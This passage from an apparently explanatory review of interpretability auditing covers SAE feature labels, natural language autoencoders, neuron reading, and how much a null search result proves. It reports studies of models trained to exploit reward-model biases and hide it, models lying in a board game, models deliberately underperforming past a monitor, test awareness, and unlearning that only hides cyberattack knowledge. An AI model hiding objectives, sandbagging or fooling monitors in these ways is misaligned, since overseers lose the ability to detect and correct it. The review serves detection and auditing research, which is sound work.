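
The token position where a model represents a concept can also change between layers. Chanin and colleagues couldn't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model had already copied information about a word's first letter to the end of the prompt. An auditor who looked for the feature at the word itself in a late layer could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the model was using.

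The effect of the training text is harder to assess. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude's pretraining data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. If it only needs to be common in the dictionary's, an auditor could train a dictionary on text full of that concept, which would take far less compute than training one with a billion features. This would help only with concepts the auditor had thought of in advance.

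A dictionary can also go out of date when the model changes. Companies often *prune* a model by removing some of its weights, which makes it cheaper to run but changes its activations. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied what happens when researchers keep using a dictionary trained on the original model. They warn that features can fail unnoticed, since an overall reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of the features behaving incorrectly.

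The damage was worst when the pruning method removed the smallest weights without considering the model's activations. With every method tested, middle layers were more sensitive than early or late ones. An auditor should therefore test a dictionary on the exact version of the model that people will use, and measure errors in individual features as well as the average error.

### Whether larger dictionaries would help

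The best case for optimism comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their theory assumes that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic, or *atomic*, features and uses at most $K$ of them for any input. Number these features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. They proved that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ features recovers feature $i$ whenever

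$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks, so the dictionary recovers rarer features while keeping the common ones.

This goes against the common view that larger dictionaries mostly split broad features into narrower ones. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger sizes. More common features were more likely to persist. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' result on artificial data, in which most types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones.

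The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting or absorption will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found this for texts starting with "a". The table gives the share of texts on which the best general "a" feature fired, for three two-letter beginnings:

| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
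| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip in the middle disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones. They therefore suspect that splitting mostly comes from allowing too few active features, and predict that Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had this problem.

Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, found more absorption in larger dictionaries and doubted that changing the size or sparsity would be enough to solve it. The two studies used different kinds of activations, and Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features as their dictionaries grew. The proof by Peng and colleagues also assumes that the strengths of general and specific features vary separately. In the "short" example, both strengths are always 1, so the single direction $s + h$ fits perfectly. If the activations were sometimes $s + h$ and sometimes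 $s + 3h$, no single direction would fit both, and an SAE allowed two active features could reduce its error by representing $s$ and $h$ separately. A sparsity penalty would still favor some absorption, so the theory is more encouraging for TopK dictionaries than for ones like Claude's.

Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test of the theory. If the theory holds there, larger dictionaries with the right sparsity should have fewer gaps for common concepts, and auditors could trust a general feature more. Nobody knows the right value of $K$ for a real model, but simulations suggest that it doesn't have to be exact.

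Several of the other problems would remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that features that always occur together in the training activations can't be reliably separated without further assumptions. The theory also rules out concepts stored in exactly opposite directions, so it doesn't help with the silent features in Bal's toy model. The choice of training text would still matter too. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, only 26–59% of the features in one had a match in another. The figure for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, was at most 15%, but an auditor using dictionaries would still find many features with one collection and not with another.

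Rare concepts would remain the hardest to find. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, but some rarer features always didn't fit. A trigger phrase that a model had learned from a handful of documents would probably be among the rarest of these.

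## What audits using labelled features have found and missed

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on individual features. A full audit is a harder test because the auditor starts with a whole model, and perhaps a suspicion, and has to decide which features to examine.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test is a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as scoring answers lower if they tell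 users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without being told its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The successful teams' methods included SAE features, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

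Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount a result from Bricken and colleagues' 2025 work on automated auditors. AI agents succeeded at the same task when they had an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own data, but failed with an SAE whose training text left out the synthetic documents. The first SAE may have helped mostly by letting the agents search that data. If the data contains the fake study, a feature for biased reward models will have passages from the study among its strongest examples. The auditor can read them and then confirm the bias by asking the model for a recipe, without establishing the feature's causal role.

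The second SAE could have failed because it had no feature for the concept or because its examples contained nothing incriminating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own 2026 audit suggests the first explanation. Their agents used an SAE trained on general text and found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The SAE didn't reliably help the agents in any version of the test. Unlike a model's developer, an outside auditor usually can't train an SAE on all of the model's data.

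### Features in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Anthropic also uses interpretability to audit models before releasing them. One concern is *evaluation awareness*, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more often in some tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this work as a case study that influenced him.

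Unlike labels alone, this intervention provides evidence of a causal role. In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers also computed steering directions without a dictionary. They subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a matching prompt stating that the model was being tested. The meaning of such a direction comes from the two prompts, so researchers don't have to guess it from examples.

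Labelled features helped explain another problem with Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one case, the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which could have been a sign of deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analysed this with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how features contribute to an output. A feature labelled "ends in 91" came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. It outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

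These labels are unusually easy to check because the numbers are in the conversation. Ablating the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test the feature's effect more directly than the graph does.

### Objectives planted in Mistral and Qwen

Auditors normally have to train and label a new dictionary for every model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose labelling one shared dictionary, or *atlas*, and reusing it. Its encoder reads the activations of four reference models on the same text and produces a single list of feature activations, $z$. To audit a new model with activations $x$, the researchers keep the atlas fixed and fit only a new decoder $D$, so that $Dz$ is as close to $x$ as possible. They then train a separate SAE on the remainder:

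$$r = x - Dz$$

Because $z$ comes from the reference models, the atlas predicts the new model's activations from theirs. Anything specific to the new model should end up in $r$.

Wu and Che tested this by finetuning two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to promote a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's planetary epicycles, or belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six combinations of model and objective, intervening while the model ran reduced the planted behaviour to zero. In a second test, with three random seeds per model, the SAE trained on $r$ ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. On Mistral, an ordinary SAE and a dictionary trained on a pair of models both failed to do this.

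The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a convincing set of examples. But the reusable labels contributed little to the result, because the planted objectives were found among the remaining features, each of which needs a new label and its own tests. The researchers also knew what they had planted. An auditor who didn't would have to recognise a feature about epicycles as a hidden objective rather than just one of the model's many topics.

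A feature in the remainder isn't necessarily unusual either. The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's, so the second SAE probably learns mostly from ordinary activity that the atlas failed to capture. This makes it harder to interpret a group of features that Wu and Che found in Qwen's remainder, related to emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Steering along these features changed how Qwen framed political answers but didn't change its answers to 100 unrelated control prompts. That supports a causal role, but Wu and Che say the finding is relative to their four reference models and doesn't establish that the framing is peculiar to Qwen.

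### Deception features that stayed inactive

Labelled features did much worse in a game that gave models a reason to lie. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a board game in which players secretly belong to one of two teams. They gave each model an invented transcript of earlier rounds in which it was the secret leader of one team and the other players were demanding to know its side. A rule forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

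The researchers then checked features in Google's public SAEs for Gemma whose automated labels mentioned deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. It may have been responding to the game's secret roles rather than to lying, so its activity would need to be compared with its activity during honest answers.

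They also steered Llama 3.3 70B using more than 100 features with deception-related labels. In a version of the game with Snails and Slugs, the model led the Slugs but kept writing "I am a Snail", whether they turned the features fully down or fully up. They could use the same method on a feature for bananas to stop the model from mentioning bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels could be wrong, or that the lie depends on computations spread across many features. The labels could also be accurate but describe something narrower than lying. A feature for misinformation in the news wouldn't be expected to fire during a board game. One for betrayal might fire on stories about traitors but not on the sentence "I am a Snail", which doesn't mention betrayal. Running each feature on new stories about deception would help distinguish these explanations. A feature that fires on the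 stories but not on the lie responds to text about deception, while one that fires on neither probably has the wrong label.

The model may also not represent its answer as deception. Bluffing is a normal part of such games, so the model could represent the false claim as a good move or as a line that suits its character. An auditor could test this with a lie outside a game, such as an assistant giving a customer a false delivery date to protect a sales target. If the features fired on that lie, their failure to fire in the game would be less worrying.

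The dictionary may also have a relevant feature with a label nobody would search for, like the one about political argument in OpenAI's attribution study. A narrow feature for bluffing might also have absorbed the general one.

The steering results do little to distinguish between these explanations. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, and steering with features one at a time can miss a role that several share. The banana test shows that the tool could suppress a topic, but the model can lie about its team without mentioning a particular topic. It would be more informative to define $F$ as the logit for "Snail" minus the logit for "Slug", use attribution to find the features that favour the lie, and read their labels afterwards.

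DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, then compared average feature activations between the prompts on which it traded and those on which it refused. The two groups were separate in plots of the activations. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions", so they may reflect the wording of the prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by a 70B model's responses, yet features from an 8B model also separated the groups. This suggests that at least part of the difference lies in the prompts rather than in the decision to trade.

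### Features that predict wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty of automatically scoring lies in a game. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of these questions to test whether features that predict a model's errors also cause them. They chose features by their statistical relation to wrong answers, without using feature labels.

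Simple classifiers for Gemma 3 1B and 4B could partly tell wrong answers from right ones using feature activations at the end of the prompt. Their average AUROC was 0.715, which means that a random wrong answer got a higher error score than a random right one 71.5% of the time. Random active features can predict errors almost as well as specially chosen ones. In a separate comparison, random active features scored 0.761, while 100 features chosen by HalluSAE, a published method for detecting false answers, scored 0.775.

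Many predictive features tracked irrelevant details, such as which letter was correct or how the prompt was formatted. The researchers screened 81,304 candidates for such problems, and 2,205 passed. They then narrowed these to 55, partly by checking each feature's direct effect on the answer letters. They calculated this effect as $d_i \cdot u$, as in the "apologies" example, with $u$ now the difference between the directions for the correct letter and the strongest wrong one.

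They then changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. When they did this on the question or the answer options, the results were:

| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin between the correct letter and the strongest wrong one | 0.187 | 0.146 |
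| Wrong answers that became correct | 35 | 8 |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random ones, and chance would not easily explain the difference. But they also made about as many correct answers wrong. The direction of their effects was inconsistent when the researchers reordered the options or reformatted the prompt, so "causes errors" would be a poor label for them.

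The HalluSAE features show that a large effect isn't enough either. Changing them at the end of the prompt moved the margin by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as changing the selected features there. But 95.5% of the HalluSAE features had failed the screen for irrelevant details in every setting where the method chose them, and changing them didn't correct significantly more answers.

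The low correction rate is weaker evidence that the features played no part in the errors. The smaller model answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly and the larger one 58.6%, so they probably didn't know many of the answers, and changing a single feature is unlikely to supply a missing fact.

### Descriptions in prose

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use neither a dictionary nor strongest-activating examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser $V$ reads the activations $x$ at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild $x$. Training reduces the average error:

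$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert^2$$

The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so the text must carry a lot of information about $x$. But the loss doesn't reward explanations for being true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Some of the explanations' thought-like style therefore probably comes from those summaries.

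The most convincing result came from the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The explanations led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

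Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model that secretly exploits reward models, using an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help agents that had only the pretraining text, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake Oxford study almost immediately. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

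This benchmark favours NLAs in one respect. The researchers changed an earlier grading scheme so that an agent could succeed by finding internal evidence that the model connects its behaviour with known reward-model biases. An NLA explanation that mentions "known reward model biases" counts as such evidence. SAE features could have earned the same credit, but none represented the concept.

It is also unclear where the information in the explanations came from. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contain some knowledge of the fake study. It could name the study because the activations represent it, or because they represent a chocolate recipe, which the verbaliser associates with the study from its training. Either would help an auditor find the objective, but only the first would show what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe. Researchers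 could help distinguish the two possibilities by running the same verbaliser on activations from a version of the model not trained on the documents. The choice of layer also matters, since NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

Some of the explanations' claims are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers found these patterns in claims about the text, which they could check. They don't know whether they also hold for claims about the model's internal processing.

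Measurements of evaluation awareness illustrate a related difficulty. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as aware if the explanation for any one of them referred to a test. If a fraction $q$ of explanations did so by mistake, independently, the share of answers wrongly counted would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

With one mistake in 1,000 explanations, this is already about 5%. On real coding sessions, 2 of 50 answers counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test.

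Steering partly supports this measure. Steering the model towards its representation of being tested increased the measured awareness on all six evaluations tested, and steering the other way reduced it. But on a blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model had openly stated. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the model's statements of awareness didn't mention it.

NLAs therefore remove the need to infer a label from examples, but someone still has to check whether the description is accurate and whether what it describes affects the output. The NLA loss, like the standard SAE loss, doesn't include anything the model computes after $x$. But the reconstructor makes a causal test fairly easy. An auditor can edit an explanation, turn both versions back into activations, and steer with the difference. When the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse"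 in explanations of a half-written couplet, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

The compute that NLAs require limits how widely auditors can use them. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each explanation, so explaining every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Dictionaries are much better suited to continuous monitoring.

### Reading neurons directly

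In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for returning to the model's own neurons. He estimates that, besides the neuron poles with one main function, about 7% of poles in Qwen3-32B have two related functions and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of functions to neurons that start responding to related inputs during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as a single function.

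Reading neurons avoids reconstruction error and the risk of missing a feature because the dictionary is too small. A neuron is also part of the model's own computation, so ablating it removes something the model uses. But a description of a neuron's inputs can still miss what the neuron outputs. Cammarata reports this problem with one of his tools, in the case of a neuron that fires on text about the Titanic. The neuron was often firing because "boat" came next, but it seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool showed only earlier text.

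Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Neurons look much less mixed when judged by what they write than by what activates them. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* selects neurons partly by their top-activating passages, alongside a readout of what each one writes, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

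An auditor also needs to know how many neurons to read. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest neurons in each layer for each token. In a Qwen model that uses a few of its blocks of neurons at a time, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A small rise in average loss could also hide the removal of a neuron that matters only in rare situations.

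Like a feature's label, a neuron's description could be clear and still miss the situation in which a model misbehaves, if the corpus contains no text like it. Audits are often meant to find such situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problematic behaviour before anyone had seen it.

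### Changed priorities at the laboratories

In December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved on from breaking models into components. The team now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate a series of real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. A year earlier, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

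It is easier to tell whether a feature caused a behaviour after an incident, because investigators have the conversation and know what the model did. They can test whether candidate features contributed to that action without a correct label for every feature in the model. In its May 2026 research notes, Anthropic also describes preliminary work in which a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change behaviour, which could help investigators choose which features to test.

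Lindsey wants tools that monitor a model in use, inspect its activations directly and catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, including behaviour the model never mentions. Such a monitor can work without evidence of a feature's causal role, but it must be sensitive and specific in new conversations. *The Secret Agenda* suggests that a label containing the word "deception" does not guarantee either property.

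## What a search that finds nothing can establish

In *The Secret Agenda*, most of the deception features stayed inactive while the models lied. An auditor with only those readings might have reported that the models had no concept of deception. How strongly a null result supports such a report depends on what it means for a concept to be absent and on how often the search finds concepts that are present.

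### Three meanings of "absent"

| Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Not represented anywhere: the weights don't hold the concept in any form | Attempts to bring the concept back by retraining, compared with a model that never learned it |
| Represented but not used: the concept has no effect on the behaviour in question | Ablation of everything related to the concept, all at once, on prompts that produce the behaviour |
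| Not active on the inputs tried | A detector of known sensitivity, run on inputs like the ones the model will meet |

The claim that a concept isn't represented anywhere is the hardest to support, because activations only show what the model does with the texts it was given. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of *unlearning*, extra training meant to make a model forget something, where researchers know that the model had the knowledge to begin with.

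The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes two "student" models that had the same outputs as an "oracle" model without a particular capability. One student started from weights that already held the capability, and the other started from random weights. When the researchers retrained them, the first relearned the capability quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The fast relearning suggests that the first student's weights still held some trace of the capability, even though its outputs showed no sign of it.

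This test needs a comparison model that never learned the concept. No such model exists for deception, since any capable language model has been trained on a great deal of text about lying. In very small networks, researchers can inspect the weights directly instead. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two-layer networks to check whether unlearning had removed a concept or only inhibited its expression. Nobody can yet do the same for a large model.

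A concept can also be represented and have no effect on a particular answer. In research notes from November 2025, Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on some multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the researchers framed the questions as harmful. Steering a single refusal feature raised it to 93%, so the model still contained the knowledge but wasn't using it to answer.

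Researchers can look for such unexpressed knowledge in the middle layers. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) does this for unlearned models with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which is roughly

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is again the matrix that turns final activations into logits. The matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ holds the average effect, over a corpus, that small changes at layer $\ell$ have on a later layer. If the correct answer ranks near the top of $z_\ell$ but the model writes something else, the model represents the association but does not express it. The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out $\bar{J}_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that early and late layers use the same directions. Unlearning can break that assumption without removing the association, and the logit lens would then give a false null.

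To show that a model doesn't use a concept it represents, an auditor has to ablate enough of the neurons or features that represent it. When Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, the model usually kept giving the right answer until they had removed many neurons. For 15 of the facts, the number was between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. Seeing no change after ablating one neuron or feature is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't use a fact.

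The easiest claim to support is that a concept was not active on the inputs tried. If an auditor runs 10,000 randomly sampled conversations and a feature never fires, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 firings in every million conversations. The bound covers only conversations from the same source, and it doesn't apply to the concept itself if the feature often fails to fire when the concept is present.

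An example in 凤凰网's report shows how the source of the prompts limits what a search can find. Researchers had a model that brought up Israeli food only when the conversation took place in 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it.

### How much a null result changes the probability

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the concept, and let $d$ be the detection rate. If the search never reports a concept that isn't there, the probability that the model has the concept after a null result is

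$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, this is $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29. With $d = 0.95$, it is $0.025/0.525$, or about 0.05.

| Probability before the search | After a null result, $d = 0.6$ | After a null result, $d = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

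The bottom row applies to an auditor who asks whether a large language model has any concept of deception. It almost certainly does, so a null result mostly means that the search failed. A null result is much more informative when the search is for something the model could easily lack, such as a specific hidden objective.

False alarms make a null result less reassuring. If the search reports a concept in 20% of the models that don't have it, $(1-\pi)$ in the denominator becomes $0.8(1-\pi)$, and the 0.29 rises to 0.33. If the search reports the concept equally often whether or not it is there, a null result doesn't change the probability.

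Repeating a search helps only if the searches fail for different reasons. Two searches with $d = 0.6$ and independent misses would both miss the concept 16% of the time, so finding nothing in both would lower the probability that the concept is present from 0.5 to about 0.14. But if both use a dictionary that has no feature for the concept, the second search adds nothing.

### Why auditors seldom know the detection rate

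A search by label has several places to fail. The dictionary needs a feature for the concept, that feature has to fire on the texts used to collect examples, and its label has to be one that the auditor would search for and recognise. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The detection rate is then

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

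and a null result only lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.40. These numbers are invented, but auditors rarely have real ones to replace them. Measuring any of these probabilities takes a set of concepts that the model is known to have, and an auditor looking for a hidden concept doesn't have one.

Coverage is probably lower for rarer concepts than the roughly 60% found in the London boroughs test, and a concealed concept is harder to prompt for. That figure is also an average across boroughs, so the chance that a particular concept has a feature could be much higher or lower.

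### Planted concepts

One way to estimate the detection rate is to plant concepts or behaviours in copies of the model and have an auditor look for them without knowing what they are. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the probability of finding all $n$ is $(1-m)^n$. Finding 60 out of 60 gives a 95% upper bound on $m$ where this probability equals 0.05:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

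An auditor who found 60 out of 60 could claim a detection rate of at least about 95%, or a miss rate of at most about 5%. One miss in 60 would raise the bound on the miss rate to about 8%, and three misses would raise it to about 12%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would need to find about 300 out of 300.

The 60 cases have to differ substantially from one another, because 60 versions of the same dessert-brand objective would mostly repeat one test. The cases also have to resemble the concept the auditor is worried about in how the model learned it, how rarely it matters, and whether the model conceals it.

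Concealment can greatly increase how much a monitor misses. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2–6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. An auditor who measured the miss rate only on unaware models would have underestimated the rate for aware models several times over.

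Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 work includes an audit of this kind, using neurons instead of a dictionary. According to 凤凰网, the auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which examined 68 finetuned models. Of these, 58 had planted behaviours, such as false beliefs, and 10 were clean controls. Some models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, even when the user guessed correctly. Claude audited each model with a planted behaviour three times with each set of tools:

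| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

With neuron readings, Claude identified the Israeli food behaviour in all three attempts, although the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. This is strong evidence that looking inside a model can find things that don't appear in its answers.

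Even with the best tools, a quarter of the audits were incorrect. If every incorrect audit had been a null result, a null result would lower a 0.5 probability that a problem exists only to 0.20. The true figure could be lower, because some incorrect audits may have found a problem and misdescribed it. It could also be higher in practice, because the researchers compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and an auditor looking for a concept learned in pretraining has no original model to compare against. The three attempts on each model also aren't independent, so the 174 audits provide less evidence than 174 separate cases would.

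### A probe that merges two states

A search may not prove absence even if all its labels are correct. Mahran gives a simple proof that applies to any *probe*, meaning any function $p$ that reads a model's internal state. Let $\phi(s)$ be the model's state on input $s$. A function gives the same result for the same state, so if $p(\phi(s_1))$ and $p(\phi(s_2))$ differ, then $\phi(s_1)$ and $\phi(s_2)$ must differ too. A probe can therefore show that a distinction is present.

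The reverse doesn't hold if the probe *merges* states, that is, gives the same reading for two different states the model can produce. Suppose a model's state is $(1, 0)$ when it tells the truth and $(1, 1)$ when it lies, and a probe reads only the first number, which is 1 in both cases. The readings would be the same for a model whose state is $(1, 0)$ in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the model distinguishes lying from telling the truth.

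A search can prove that something is absent only if the probe loses none of the information in the state it reads. A dictionary's features lose some of it, because they leave out the information in the reconstruction error. A list of feature labels loses even more, because it doesn't include how strongly each feature fires. Even a probe that lost nothing could prove absence only at the layer and tokens it read.

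The theorem rules out proof, but audits can still be useful because a probe that merges some states can still have a high detection rate. A "distinction" is much weaker than a concept. Two sentences that differ by a comma will usually produce slightly different activations, so almost any pair of inputs is distinct in this sense. Showing that a model has a concept of deception, or uses it, requires the further evidence described above.

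### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning gives researchers a rare chance to check null results, because they know what the model had learned before. If the model fails a test of that knowledge after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone, or the test may have missed it.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They finetuned a model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then tested it on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. According to 凤凰网, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The finetuning hadn't supplied those other facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

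Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that researchers had trained to forget material on cyberattacks, to see how unlearning had hidden the knowledge. They tested the models with 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual format, where a model picks A, B, C or D, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the level of random guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

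凤凰网 describes two main mechanisms that were found. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seemed to work this way. In other models, the answer seemed to form about halfway through the model and then get suppressed near the output. Neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and several hundred times as active with one method.

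The interventions are the strongest part of the study. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must have kept most of those answers. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also brought back some of the correct answers. This evidence is slightly weaker because the restored neurons could have carried some of the knowledge themselves.

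Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The count of 14 of 23 models is weaker evidence than the interventions, because correct answers can sometimes be easier to guess from their wording. It would help to know how a model that never learned the subject ranks them. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may have hidden it in a way that this test misses.

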